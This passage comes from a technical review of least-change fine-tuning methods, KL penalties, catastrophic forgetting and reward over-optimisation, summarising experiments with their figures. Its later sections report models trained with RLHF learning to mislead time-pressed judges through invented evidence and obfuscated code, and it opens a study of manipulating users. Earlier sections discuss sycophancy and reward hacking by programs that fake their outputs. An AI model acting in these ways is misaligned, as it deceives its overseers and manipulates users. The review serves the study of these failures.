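Farquhar and colleagues accept that removing an incentive is enough only when the protected variable is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already encounter many conflicting influences, but acknowledge that stability is hard to prove.

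Everitt and colleagues defend the approach by comparing it with isolating or encrypting the reward process. They expect a sufficiently capable agent to find a way around most barriers, whereas an agent with nothing to gain from tampering has no reason to look for one. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, since people usually help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count, and AI assistants might do the same.

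A distortion penalty also makes side effects easier to contain, because it keeps the policy from moving further than the specification requires. Suppose half of the essay comments under the starting policy are useful, and that 30% of the useful comments and 10% of the others contain flattery, or 20% overall. A path-specific objective removes the pressure towards flattery by giving no credit for it. The designer tilts the policy until 90% of comments are useful, a distortion of 0.37 nats. Flattery rises to 28%, only because useful comments contain it more often. If flattery were rewarded, it could reach 59% within the same 0.37 nats.

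Shapira and colleagues show how to prevent the remaining rise. Of all the policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting policy, they find the one with the smallest KL divergence from the tilted policy. It is another tilt, in which each agreeing reply loses

λ = β · ln( m₁/m₀ )

points, or none if this is negative. Applied to flattery in the essay example at β = 0.5, the formula gives a penalty of 0.22 points. Flattery returns to 20%, useful comments fall only from 90% to 89%, and the new policy is 0.017 nats from the tilted one. Because the constraint applies to how often the behaviour occurs, it covers side effects as well as flattery that earns reward. It also leaves the starting policy's own 20% in place.

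Shapira and colleagues proved this result for an exact optimum and did not train a model with the penalty. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling. Training with the penalty requires a detector that can recognise agreement. Users often only imply their views, and a reply can endorse a view by what it leaves out, so any practical detector will make mistakes. A policy trained against the detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

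## Experiments: hand-written rules imposed on trained generators

A few lines of code can reliably check whether a melody opens on its tonic or a text contains a given word, whereas a detector of flattery makes mistakes. Experiments with such simple rules are the cleanest tests of least-change methods, because the researchers know the specification exactly. When the new policy breaks a rule, the cause must lie in the weights, the penalty or the training. Two studies, from 2017 and 2020, established this approach, and later work has used larger language models and longer lists of criteria.

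### Rules of composition

Jaques and colleagues used a small network with a single layer of 100 recurrent cells, which predicted 92% of the notes in songs it had not seen. They imposed about ten rules of composition on it with three algorithms, each of which estimates the value of every possible next note, including later rewards.

Q-learning uses only half of the KL penalty, so the researchers restored some variety after training by sampling notes in proportion to the exponentials of their values. Ψ-learning uses the full penalty and a soft Bellman equation, and its value estimate includes the original network's log-probability. G-learning also uses the full penalty but estimates only the part of the value that comes from the rules, then multiplies in the original network's probabilities each time it picks a note.

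The researchers generated 100,000 melodies from each model:

| Measure | Original network | Q-learning | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessive repetition | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Large leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies opening on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Melodies with a single highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
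| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |

The penalty for repetition was the heaviest, and it eliminated nearly all repetition. Following the rule about a single highest note earned only 3 points, and all three models followed it less often than the original network had. Notes out of key also became more common in every model, although the reward penalized them. Imposing several rules at once can therefore make a policy less likely to follow a rule that it already followed at the start.

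The 28.7% in the last column has a different cause. Ψ-learning and G-learning are two ways of writing the same equation, and both used the same rules and penalty, so their exact solutions are identical. The gap between 0.6% and 28.7% must come from how training approximated that solution.

To judge how much the models had kept from the songs, the researchers measured the average log-probability that the original network gave to each model's notes. Training on the rules alone lowered this to −3.65, about the level of random notes. All three algorithms stayed above that level, with G-learning highest even though it played out of key far more often than the others. This may be partly because the original network gave high probability to repeated notes, which the G-learning melodies still contained in short runs. The average can be good despite a large deviation in one feature. It also ignores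 variety, so a model that endlessly repeated the original network's most probable note would score very well.

People recruited online then compared randomly chosen pairs of melodies, giving 192 ratings. They clearly preferred the melodies of all three trained models to those of the original network, and preferred Q-learning and Ψ-learning to G-learning. The study is good evidence that an incomplete list of rules can improve a learned policy. It is weaker evidence about the value of staying close to the original network, because listeners did not compare the model trained on the rules alone. The researchers had also chosen the penalty weight, 0.5, by ear.

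### Molecules and loopholes

The same paper applied the method to chemistry, where a string of characters can represent a molecule. A network trained on such strings produced a valid molecule only 30.3% of the time. The reward was based on validity, ease of synthesis, resemblance to drugs, and how the molecule divides between water and the solvent octanol.

The model soon began writing the single letter "N" again and again, or long chains of carbon atoms, which earned an unrealistically high score on the octanol measure. The researchers added penalties for strings shorter than any in the training data and for carbon chains longer than any in that data. In effect, these penalties further limited how far the model could depart from the data on the two features it had exploited.

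After the patches, validity rose to 35.8%, the octanol measure rose from 2.07 to 4.21, and the molecules became easier to synthesise. Drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417, although the reward included it. The new molecules were simpler and contained more carbon. Jaques and colleagues explain that simple strings are more likely to be valid and to score well on the other measures, and that the original network already gave carbon a high probability. The KL penalty therefore did little to discourage the shift, just as it does little to discourage flattery that a model already produces. They suggest a third patch, a larger reward for drug-likeness.

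### Hard rules and target rates for text

Khalifa and colleagues used the 117-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 and split the problem into two steps. The first step was to find the tilted distribution that meets the specification, which takes work only when the specification sets a target rate for a feature. In that case, they sampled 20,000 texts from the starting model, weighted each text by e^(λφ), and adjusted the multiplier λ until the weighted share of texts with the feature was close enough to the target. This is importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution using samples from another.

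The main example was GPT-2 fine-tuned on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. About 19% of biographies on English Wikipedia are about women, but only 7.4% of those the model wrote were. To raise that share to 50%, each biography of a woman must be weighted about 12.5 times as heavily as the others, so λ is ln 12.5, or about 2.53. In a sample of 20,000, the 1,480 biographies of women then have the same total weight as the other 18,520.

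These weights define the target but give no direct way to sample new texts from it, so the second step trains a network to match it. The algorithm draws a text from a proposal policy, which at first is the starting model. It then raises the network's probability of that text in proportion to the text's target weight divided by its probability under the proposal. Whenever the network gets closer to the target than the proposal is, the network becomes the new proposal.

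In tests with words of three levels of rarity, updating the proposal made training faster, and the advantage grew as the words became rarer. The word "Vampire" appears in about 9 of every 100,000 texts from GPT-2, so almost every early sample has a weight of zero and contributes nothing. Once the network writes the word more often, more of the samples contribute.

#### Seventeen hard rules

The experiments tested 17 hard rules. Nine required a particular word, four required a word from a list on a topic such as kitchens or politics, and four required a classifier to give the text a certain label, such as very positive. The experiments also compared the method with three others.

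Training on the reward alone reached high compliance fastest but moved the model furthest from GPT-2, producing texts that repeated words such as "performance" three times in a row. A second method rewarded each text by its weight in the target distribution. Since that reward is highest for the most likely text that satisfies the rule, the model trained on the "very positive" rule wrote the same sentence in all 10,000 samples, thanking readers for supporting journalism.

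The third method was penalised reward training, as Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models in 2019. Under the same rule, it produced the journalism sentence 4,418 times in 10,000 samples and another sentence 3,560 times. Its samples lost variety in a similar way in five of the 17 tests.

In theory, the optimal policy would not collapse this way. Tilting by a pass-or-fail reward preserves the relative probabilities of the texts that pass, so a sentence can make up 44% of the output only if it already made up at least 44% of the very positive texts. Training therefore did not reach the optimum. The penalty was also loose enough to allow the collapse, because the settings aimed for a divergence of 6 nats. Raising a one-in-a-million sentence to 44%, and scaling everything else down by the same factor, produces a divergence of only 5.4 nats. The comparison doesn't rule out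 that a tighter setting could have preserved more variety.

Khalifa and colleagues' method stayed closest to GPT-2 and kept the most variety overall. Its compliance was slightly lower than penalised training's, and was still below 100% but rising when they stopped training.

### A residual that nobody chose

The biographies show the same shortfall for target rates:

| Specification | Feature | Before | Target | After |
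|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| Four rates | Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| | Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| | Business and politics | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| | Sport | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |
| A hard rule and a rate | Science | 1.2% | 100% | 74.7% |
| | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 28.8% |

The 50% target can be met exactly because the starting model writes biographies of both kinds. The exact solution has a distortion of 0.65 nats. The model fell 13 points short because of the procedure, not because of a deliberate trade against distortion.

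Both steps may have contributed. The researchers stopped adjusting the multipliers when the squared error fell below 0.01, which for a single rate allows an error of up to 10 percentage points. The target that the network learned to imitate could therefore have contained as few as 40% women. Science ended 20 points short, twice what that tolerance allows, so at least half of its gap arose when the network failed to match its target. The 17 hard rules had no multipliers to fit, so their whole shortfall came from training.

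A separate test by Khalifa and colleagues suggests that the difficulty isn't specific to their algorithm. They drew a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing", and trained the model on most of these in the ordinary way, holding back the rest for checking. When the model was best at predicting the held-back texts, only 56% of its own texts contained the word. Further training raised the share, but by then the model had begun to memorise its examples, which distorted it more than the rule requires.

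*Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (2025) addresses the same problem, finding the model closest to the original that meets a set of target rates. One of its two methods allows the model to miss the targets, and minimises the size of the violation plus a weight times the KL divergence. In its experiments, a larger weight keeps the model closer to the original but leaves a larger violation, so the designer again decides how much violation to accept.

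### Enforcing the rule during generation

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, prove that for some rules no training method can reach the exact conditioned distribution. They imagine a starting model that writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a rule that accepts only correct solutions. A model that matched the conditioned distribution would never write an unsolvable puzzle, so its probabilities would quickly show whether any given puzzle can be solved. That would contradict the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP. The theorem covers contrived cases and doesn't explain why a network has trouble with a single word. Ordinary training also never reduces the probability of any word to exactly zero, which is a simpler obstacle and applies to every hard rule.

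A designer can instead block forbidden words as the model writes, but this distorts the distribution more than conditioning does. In the four-reply example, A and B open with "It", and only A lacks a source. If the designer blocks A's continuation after "It", the model still opens with "It" 80% of the time and then has to write B. The probabilities of B, C and D become 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, whereas conditioning gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The distortion is 0.78 nats instead of 0.69. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) notes that only conditioning preserves the relative probabilities of everything the rule permits.

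Kim and colleagues combine training with rejection. They train a network towards the target with the algorithm from the 2020 study, then draw texts from it until one passes. In their first test, Gemma-2B, an open model from Google, had to include "amazing" in a text of 30 tokens. Training raised the pass rate from 0.23% to 41.6%, so a compliant text took about 2.4 draws instead of 435. In the second, a model had to end a story on a very positive sentence after a gloomy opening, and training raised the pass rate from 0.5% to 30.6%. Rejection removes all the remaining failures, and the texts stayed about as varied as those from the exact target.

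The researchers also tried asking the model to include "amazing" and discarding the texts that left it out. Many more texts passed without any training, but they resembled one another much more, and the word tended to appear near the start. A measure of shared five-token sequences was 0.156 for these texts, against 0.032 for the exact target and 0.040 for the trained model. An instruction is the easiest way to impose a rule, but in this test it distorted the policy more than training did. Any method that achieves full compliance with so rare a rule must diverge from the original model by at least 6.1 nats. Kim and colleagues measure divergence from the exact target, so their figures show only the distortion beyond that minimum.

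### From rules to rubrics

Recent work on large language models often replaces the single rule with a rubric, a written list of criteria that another language model checks one by one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the method's spread and lists reward hacking through language as an open problem. The training objective often includes the familiar KL penalty, which keeps the trained policy near the initial one, as in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a model researches each prompt to write its rubric.

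*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on prompts that each came with about seven expert-written criteria. The average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 by the 25th training step, then fell to 0.629 by the 45th. The gain is uncertain because the researchers picked the best of ten checkpoints using the same 81 prompts. When a different judge scored fresh replies, the gain shrank to 0.023, which chance could easily explain. Scores on style and format criteria improved most.

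The replies also became a third shorter on average, from 1,097 tokens to 733. Rao and Callison-Burch report that the KL divergence stayed below 0.003 throughout, and list this among several signs of healthy training. If the figure is for whole replies, it is hard to reconcile with such a large change in length. If it is a per-token average measured against the starting model, it could total about 2 nats over 733 tokens.

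*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) varied the KL penalty in models that answered health questions. Plain rubric training lowered the appropriateness of the answers, as scored by another language model, from 54.1 to 26.0 in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 62.5 to 29.5 in an 8-billion-parameter model. Ordinary training on example answers raised both scores, so the drop wasn't an inevitable result of further training.

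Penalty weights up to 0.01 did not improve the appropriateness score of plain rubric training, and its coverage score fell. A weight of 0.04 prevented most of the harm but also left little improvement. At that weight, the smaller model trained with the paper's redesigned rubrics scored 53.6 for appropriateness, almost the same as before training. This was 4.3 points above plain rubric training, which therefore scored about 49. Coverage with the redesigned rubrics was only 28.4, against 26.6 for the untrained model.

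### What rule experiments leave out

In the older experiments, the generators had nobody to influence during training. A search for the word "amazing" gives the same result whatever else the text contains, and listeners rated the melodies only after training had ended, so their ratings didn't affect the reward. The classifiers and rubric judges are easier to mislead, but they score each reply separately, and a model can't change how they score the next one.

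The tasks were also mostly harmless and short. A dull tune or a missing keyword hardly matters, so the researchers had little reason to look for rare, severe failures, and samples of 10,000 or 100,000 would miss most of them. The GPT-2 texts were 25 or 40 tokens long, far fewer than the 256 tokens available to the silent teacher in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues. An assistant in a long conversation has many times more tokens available.

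## Experiments: how far reward training moves a language model

The rule experiments measured how close a trained model came to the exact solution on short texts. Studies of larger language models mostly use a more practical measure, which is how much worse a model gets at other tasks after training on one. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. Measuring it reveals deviations that the specification didn't require, but only in the skills tested.

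### Learning from rewards and learning from examples

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of teaching a model a new task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers, which in this study came mostly from stronger models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and earns a point for each correct one. The researchers used a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO, without a KL penalty. GRPO draws several answers to each question, raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest.

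The researchers trained Qwen 2.5, an open language model with 3 billion parameters, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including common sense, factual knowledge and programming, and the robot on opening and closing drawers. Settings such as the learning rate affect both learning and forgetting, so they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs. The reward-trained models improved on the new task and lost almost no performance on the other tests. Models trained by imitation reached similar scores on the new task only with substantial losses on the other tests, and these losses were worst after training on mathematics.

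The best predictor of these losses was KL(start ‖ new), the forward divergence, measured on prompts from the new task. To test this over many more runs, the researchers built a small network that recognised handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. For digits, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so a picture of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8.

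A task with several right answers has solutions both close to the starting network and far from it. Suppose that, for an even digit, the starting network gives each even label a probability of 0.18 and each odd label 0.02. Conditioning on the right parity gives each even label 0.20, at a distortion of 0.11 nats. A network that always answers "0" is just as accurate, but its distortion is 1.71 nats. One of the imitation runs trained the network to answer this way, with 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one.

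A curve based on forward KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across the digit runs. Reverse KL accounted for 93%, and measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58%. For the language models, forward KL accounted for 71%. A digit network trained by imitation on labels drawn from the conditioned distribution forgot even less than the reward-trained network. Reward training therefore preserves old skills because it ends up near the starting policy, and imitation can preserve them better if its examples come from a distribution even closer to that policy.

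### Why a model's own answers help

Reinforcement learning differs from imitation in two ways that might explain this. It learns from the model's own current answers, known as on-policy data, and it lowers the probability of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the chemistry task. A method that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while a method that used correct and incorrect answers from other models behaved like imitation. The on-policy data therefore explained the difference.

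Shenfeld and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. The correct answers among a model's own samples follow the least-change solution for a hard rule. Repeatedly sampling from the model and fitting it to the correct answers leads to the closest policy that is always correct. The proof assumes that the policies the network can represent form an exponential family, which they acknowledge is not generally true of neural networks.

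It also requires each fit to be nearly exact, whereas ordinary training takes small steps. GRPO with small steps and no penalty gives a different result, according to *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026). Each step reinforces a likely answer more than an equally correct but unlikely one, because the likely answer appears more often among the samples. In the four-reply example, the policy would end up always giving B, which is 1.20 nats from the starting policy, compared with 0.69 for conditioning.

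A KL penalty can prevent this narrowing. Nicolicioiu and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 actions, with two separate groups of equally rewarded actions. GRPO kept both groups at every penalty weight above zero. So reward training without a penalty can stay much closer to the starting policy than imitation, but still move further than the specification requires.

### How much the explicit penalty contributes

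*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) tested four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The new tasks were following detailed instructions, general knowledge, and arithmetic puzzles. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned the knowledge task by imitating a larger model, it gained 11.1 percentage points on that task and lost an average of 38.5 points on the others. When it was trained with GRPO instead, it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing on the others.

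These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05. Removing the penalty left the balance between learning and forgetting about the same, except when the Llama models learned to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues therefore also credit on-policy data rather than the penalty.

Another of their tests is harder to reconcile with the theory. They sampled answers from each model before training, kept the correct ones and trained the model to imitate them. The target was therefore the least-change solution itself. The models still forgot a great deal. The table gives the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points, and the forward KL divergence on the new task for the smallest Qwen model:

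| New task | Imitating its own earlier answers | Imitating a larger model | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 3.0 lost, KL 25.0 | 6.2 lost, KL 47.8 | 0.6 lost, KL 1.5 |
| Knowledge | 14.0 lost, KL 3.0 | 11.9 lost, KL 9.2 | 0.5 lost, KL 0.4 |
| Arithmetic | 19.5 lost, KL 896.1 | 29.5 lost, KL 846.6 | 0.9 lost, KL 34.9 |

The trained models ended up far from a target that should have been close, probably because they learned the particular answers in a fixed collection instead of the distribution those answers were drawn from. GPT-2 did the same when Khalifa and colleagues trained it on texts containing "amazing". Drawing new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting and requires much less computation than sampling at every step.

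### Does divergence predict forgetting?

GRPO has the smallest divergence and the smallest loss in every row of the table. But its divergence of 34.9 on arithmetic came with a loss of less than one point, while a divergence of 3.0 on knowledge came with a loss of 14. On both knowledge and arithmetic, the kind of imitation with the larger divergence had the smaller loss, so the two don't always rise together even if each new task has its own curve, as Shenfeld and colleagues could argue. Across all their runs, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and loss. They estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, so some of the scatter may be measurement error.

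Later results are also mixed. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on school mathematics scored lower for safety and helpfulness the further they moved from their starting point. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), greater divergence was associated with more forgetting on one dataset and often with less on another, though each comparison had only six models. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found a clear link between drift and forgetting for evolution strategies, which train a model by trying random changes to its weights, but none for GRPO. The GRPO runs had a KL penalty and drifted little, so they may have varied too little to show a link.

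Researchers also disagree about the effect of model size. The larger models in *Robust Policy Optimization* lost less, but Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off in imitation training at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They say nobody knows whether their law holds for the largest models.

### The two directions of KL

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* studies forgetting in a model with only two kinds of output, old and new. Let b be the share of old outputs. If the two kinds don't overlap and the model already produces each kind perfectly, the loss from imitating new examples alone is

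ln( 1/(1 − b) )

This is 1.39 at b = 0.75, 0.69 at b = 0.5, and 0 at b = 0. Imitation therefore eliminates the old outputs, although the model could have kept them and produced the new kind just as well. Imitation minimises the forward divergence here. Reward training with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence from a target that includes some old behaviour, so it keeps the old share at the target's level. If the two kinds of output overlap slightly, learning the new kind also disturbs the old one, but this effect shrinks exponentially as they move apart.

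The two methods have different targets in this comparison, a point *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) makes about a similar analysis. If a fraction of the imitation examples come from the old behaviour, imitation preserves exactly that fraction. If the target contains no old behaviour, the reverse divergence from it is infinite until b reaches zero. In this model, the old behaviour survives because the target contains it, whichever direction of the divergence the designer chooses.

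Simulations by Chen and colleagues also show that the direction of the KL divergence doesn't by itself determine how much a model forgets. They fitted bell curves to a target with an old peak and a new one. When the model had a single peak, forward KL led to slightly less forgetting. When it had two, reverse KL led to less, but it also caused some forgetting when the new peak was far from the old one.

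All three works favour training on a model's own outputs, but they differ over the penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty and Chen and colleagues found it mostly unnecessary, while the mathematical account assumes a target that retains old behaviour, which a penalty provides. None of them explains why learning chemistry should make a model worse at programming. In the two-part model, old and new outputs compete for shares of one distribution, but a language model has a separate distribution for every prompt, and these affect one another only because they share weights. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined a 3-billion-parameter model and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of its original internal circuits than imitation did. This may be part of the explanation, but the evidence comes from one model and one task.

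### When the proxy score rises and the true score falls

Forgetting affects behaviour that the reward doesn't mention, but moving further from the starting policy can also harm the behaviour that the reward is meant to improve. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as the true reward, because collecting human judgements throughout training would have been too expensive, and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and then fell.

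For best-of-n sampling, they fitted the gain in true score with the formula

gain = d · (a − b · d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that value. Because d is a square root, a policy with four times the best divergence has lost everything it gained. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with b · ln d in place of b · d. A KL penalty didn't raise the true score available at a given divergence, and had much the same effect as stopping training early.

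*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studied how the height of the peak depends on the amount of preference data. It trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and chose the best n up to 8,192 for each. The peak gain grew very slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it followed this formula exactly, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak gain by only 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992, so the data hardly distinguish the two formulas. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots true scores against KL for reward models that write out their judgements, but its KL records are incomplete and it fits no law to them, so its results can't be used to confirm or correct the 2022 curves.

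### KL terms in current training recipes

When a program can check the final answer, as in mathematics and coding, some researchers leave out the KL penalty. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) sets its weight to zero, citing earlier evidence that models perform better without it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes the usual argument for removing the penalty, that a model learning to reason at length will naturally move away from its starting policy. Nicolicioiu and colleagues add that developers rarely train to convergence, so a model usually stays fairly close to its starting policy even without a penalty.

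*APO* (2025) compared training with and without the penalty in models that reason about images. The model without the penalty learned faster at first, but its reasoning score later fell while the penalised model's score kept rising. The penalised model also did better on general benchmarks throughout. The paper still attributes larger gains on reasoning tasks to removing the penalty, so the better choice depends on when training stops and how much the designer values other abilities.

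*Scaling Up RL* keeps the penalty because it stabilises training, preserves variety and discourages the model from fitting accidental features of the reward. But in long runs the penalty came to dominate the objective, and progress slowed, so the reference policy was periodically replaced with a more recent version of the model. This lets learning continue, but it also allows distortion to accumulate. Suppose a habit appears in 1% of replies and each of four stages triples its odds. Each stage diverges from the one before by at most 0.14 nats, but after all four the habit appears in 45% of replies and the policy has diverged from the original by 1.39 nats.

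The main experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) train from scratch and penalise divergence from the version of the policy that generated the latest samples, with a weight of 0.04. The penalty therefore does not serve to preserve an earlier model. Removing it increased GRPO's errors when rewards were rare and came only at the end of a task. For a language model solving school mathematics problems, the paper used a weight of only 0.001.

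Even a recipe with a KL term may not aim at the tilted policy. GRPO commonly estimates the divergence at each token as

ρ − 1 − ln ρ

where ρ is the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the new one. Averaged over the new policy's tokens, ρ equals 1, so the estimate averages to KL(new ‖ start). But training follows the gradient, not the value. If the algorithm differentiates this formula while treating the sampled tokens as fixed, it obtains on average the gradient of KL(start ‖ new), which has a different optimum. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* identifies a further gap. A penalty on each token separately ignores the divergence that the token leads to later, which the soft Bellman equation would count.

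### When the check is noisy

Checkable rewards can be wrong too. For example, a test suite may pass a faulty program or reject a good one. Rad and colleagues measure a checker's quality by J, the share of correct answers it passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. In their analysis, which has no KL penalty, training eventually makes every answer correct as long as J is positive, though noise in the checker slows learning. If J is negative, training eventually makes every answer wrong.

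They tested this on Python problems by randomly flipping the results of a reliable checker. The model solved 12.8% of held-out problems before training. After two passes through the training data, it solved 20.8% with no flips and about 15% to 16% with J = 0.3. With J = 0 it solved 13.4%, and with J = −0.1 it solved only 0.2%.

In theory, a KL penalty replaces these extremes with a balance point. The exact solution of the penalised objective multiplies the starting odds of a correct answer by e^(J/β), where J is the average reward for a correct answer minus the average reward for a wrong one. If the starting policy is right half the time and β = 0.1, accuracy rises to 95% with J = 0.3 and falls to 27% with J = −0.1. GRPO rescales its rewards, so its balance point is different, but Rad and colleagues prove that it lies on the same side of the starting accuracy. The penalty therefore limits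 how far a misleading checker lowers accuracy, but accuracy still falls. Rad and colleagues set β to zero in all their experiments, so this part of the analysis is untested.

The random flips also leave out consistent errors. Suppose half of a model's programs are correct and pass 90% of the time, while 2.5% merely print the expected outputs and always pass. If all the other wrong programs fail, J is high, at 0.85, yet the fake programs get a higher average reward than the correct ones, so tilting at β = 0.02 raises their share from 2.5% to 88%.

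### What a low average divergence leaves open

A low average divergence is weak evidence that a model has kept behaviour the reward didn't measure. Developers usually measure divergence on prompts from the new task, but the behaviour may appear only on other prompts. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a limit on forgetting from the divergence on the old task's prompts, and notes that a divergence penalty on the new task's prompts protects old skills only when the two sets of prompts are similar.

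Averaging over a broad set of prompts can also hide a serious change. Suppose a model refused a certain dangerous request 99% of the time before training and only 10% afterwards. The divergence on that prompt is 3.8 nats. If such requests make up one in 10,000 of the measured prompts, they add only 0.0004 nats to the average.

For the prompts on which it was measured, KL divergence limits how much the rate of any behaviour can change. By Pinsker's inequality, the change is at most the square root of half the divergence of the whole reply. Ruling out a change of more than one percentage point requires a divergence below 0.0002 nats. A divergence of 0.4 nats, the lowest in Chen and colleagues' table, allows a change of up to 45 points. The actual change may be much smaller, so a high divergence doesn't prove that the model has lost anything valuable.

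Direct tests are more informative about the behaviour they cover. Chen and colleagues tested their models on other tasks, including two safety benchmarks, and on general conversation. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's replies won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4's. After GRPO training on each of the three tasks, its win rate was between 41.2% and 43.1%. After imitation training on the same tasks, it was 23.5%, 11.6% and 0%.

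## Experiments and deployment records: manipulation of users and graders

Win rates and approval scores are only as reliable as the judges that produce them. If training teaches a model to mislead its judges, its scores rise even though its answers are no better. To detect this, researchers need tasks whose right answers they already know, just as they needed a second reward model to stand in for the truth when plotting the over-optimisation curves.

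### Wrong answers that convince hurried judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is reward training based on people's judgements. In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. People working without time limits had already determined the right answers and written about 34 tests for each program.

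The researchers trained two open models with 7 billion parameters. For each task they took 250 questions and had people judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program.

The experiments with questions used two different reward models, one trained on careful, untimed judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For programs, the reward was 1 for passing the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. A pilot study found that people check a program with two or three simple tests of their own, and this reward agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another.

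| Reward used in training | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, untimed judgements | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues report that correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Both figures in the last column come from the same problems, the ones that both versions of the model got wrong. After the model was trained on the untimed judgements, the judges did worse than if they had picked between the two answers at random. Approval and false approval both rose, so the trained models show deceptive inflation relative to their starting policies.

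The judges spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the original models' outputs. Other models, trained directly on correctness, became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reward training itself, caused the models to mislead people.

After training, the question-answering model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions. Judges couldn't follow the logic, so they had to rely on tests. In one example, the trained model's incorrect program passed every test the judge thought of but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's attempt.

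The programming result follows partly from the experiment's design, because a reward for passing simple tests favours programs that fool people who write simple tests. It also comes from ten judges and has a p-value of 0.049. The Chatbot Arena result is closer to ordinary practice. But judges had three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens, which takes about a quarter of an hour to read, so they had to rely on the model's argument. The study didn't vary the time limit, and more time might well have reduced the effect.

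Wen and colleagues found that a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, did little better than chance at detecting errors in a model they hadn't deliberately trained to make them. A similar probe had detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

### Targeting the users who reward it

The model in Wen's study did not know who its judges were, so it could learn only tricks that work on people in general. A chat assistant often knows something about the user who will rate it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when users' ratings are the reward. Other language models simulated the users, because training a model to manipulate real people would have been costly and raised ethical problems.

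The starting policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with safety training. In each round, it talked with the simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations that earned especially good or bad ratings. There were four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
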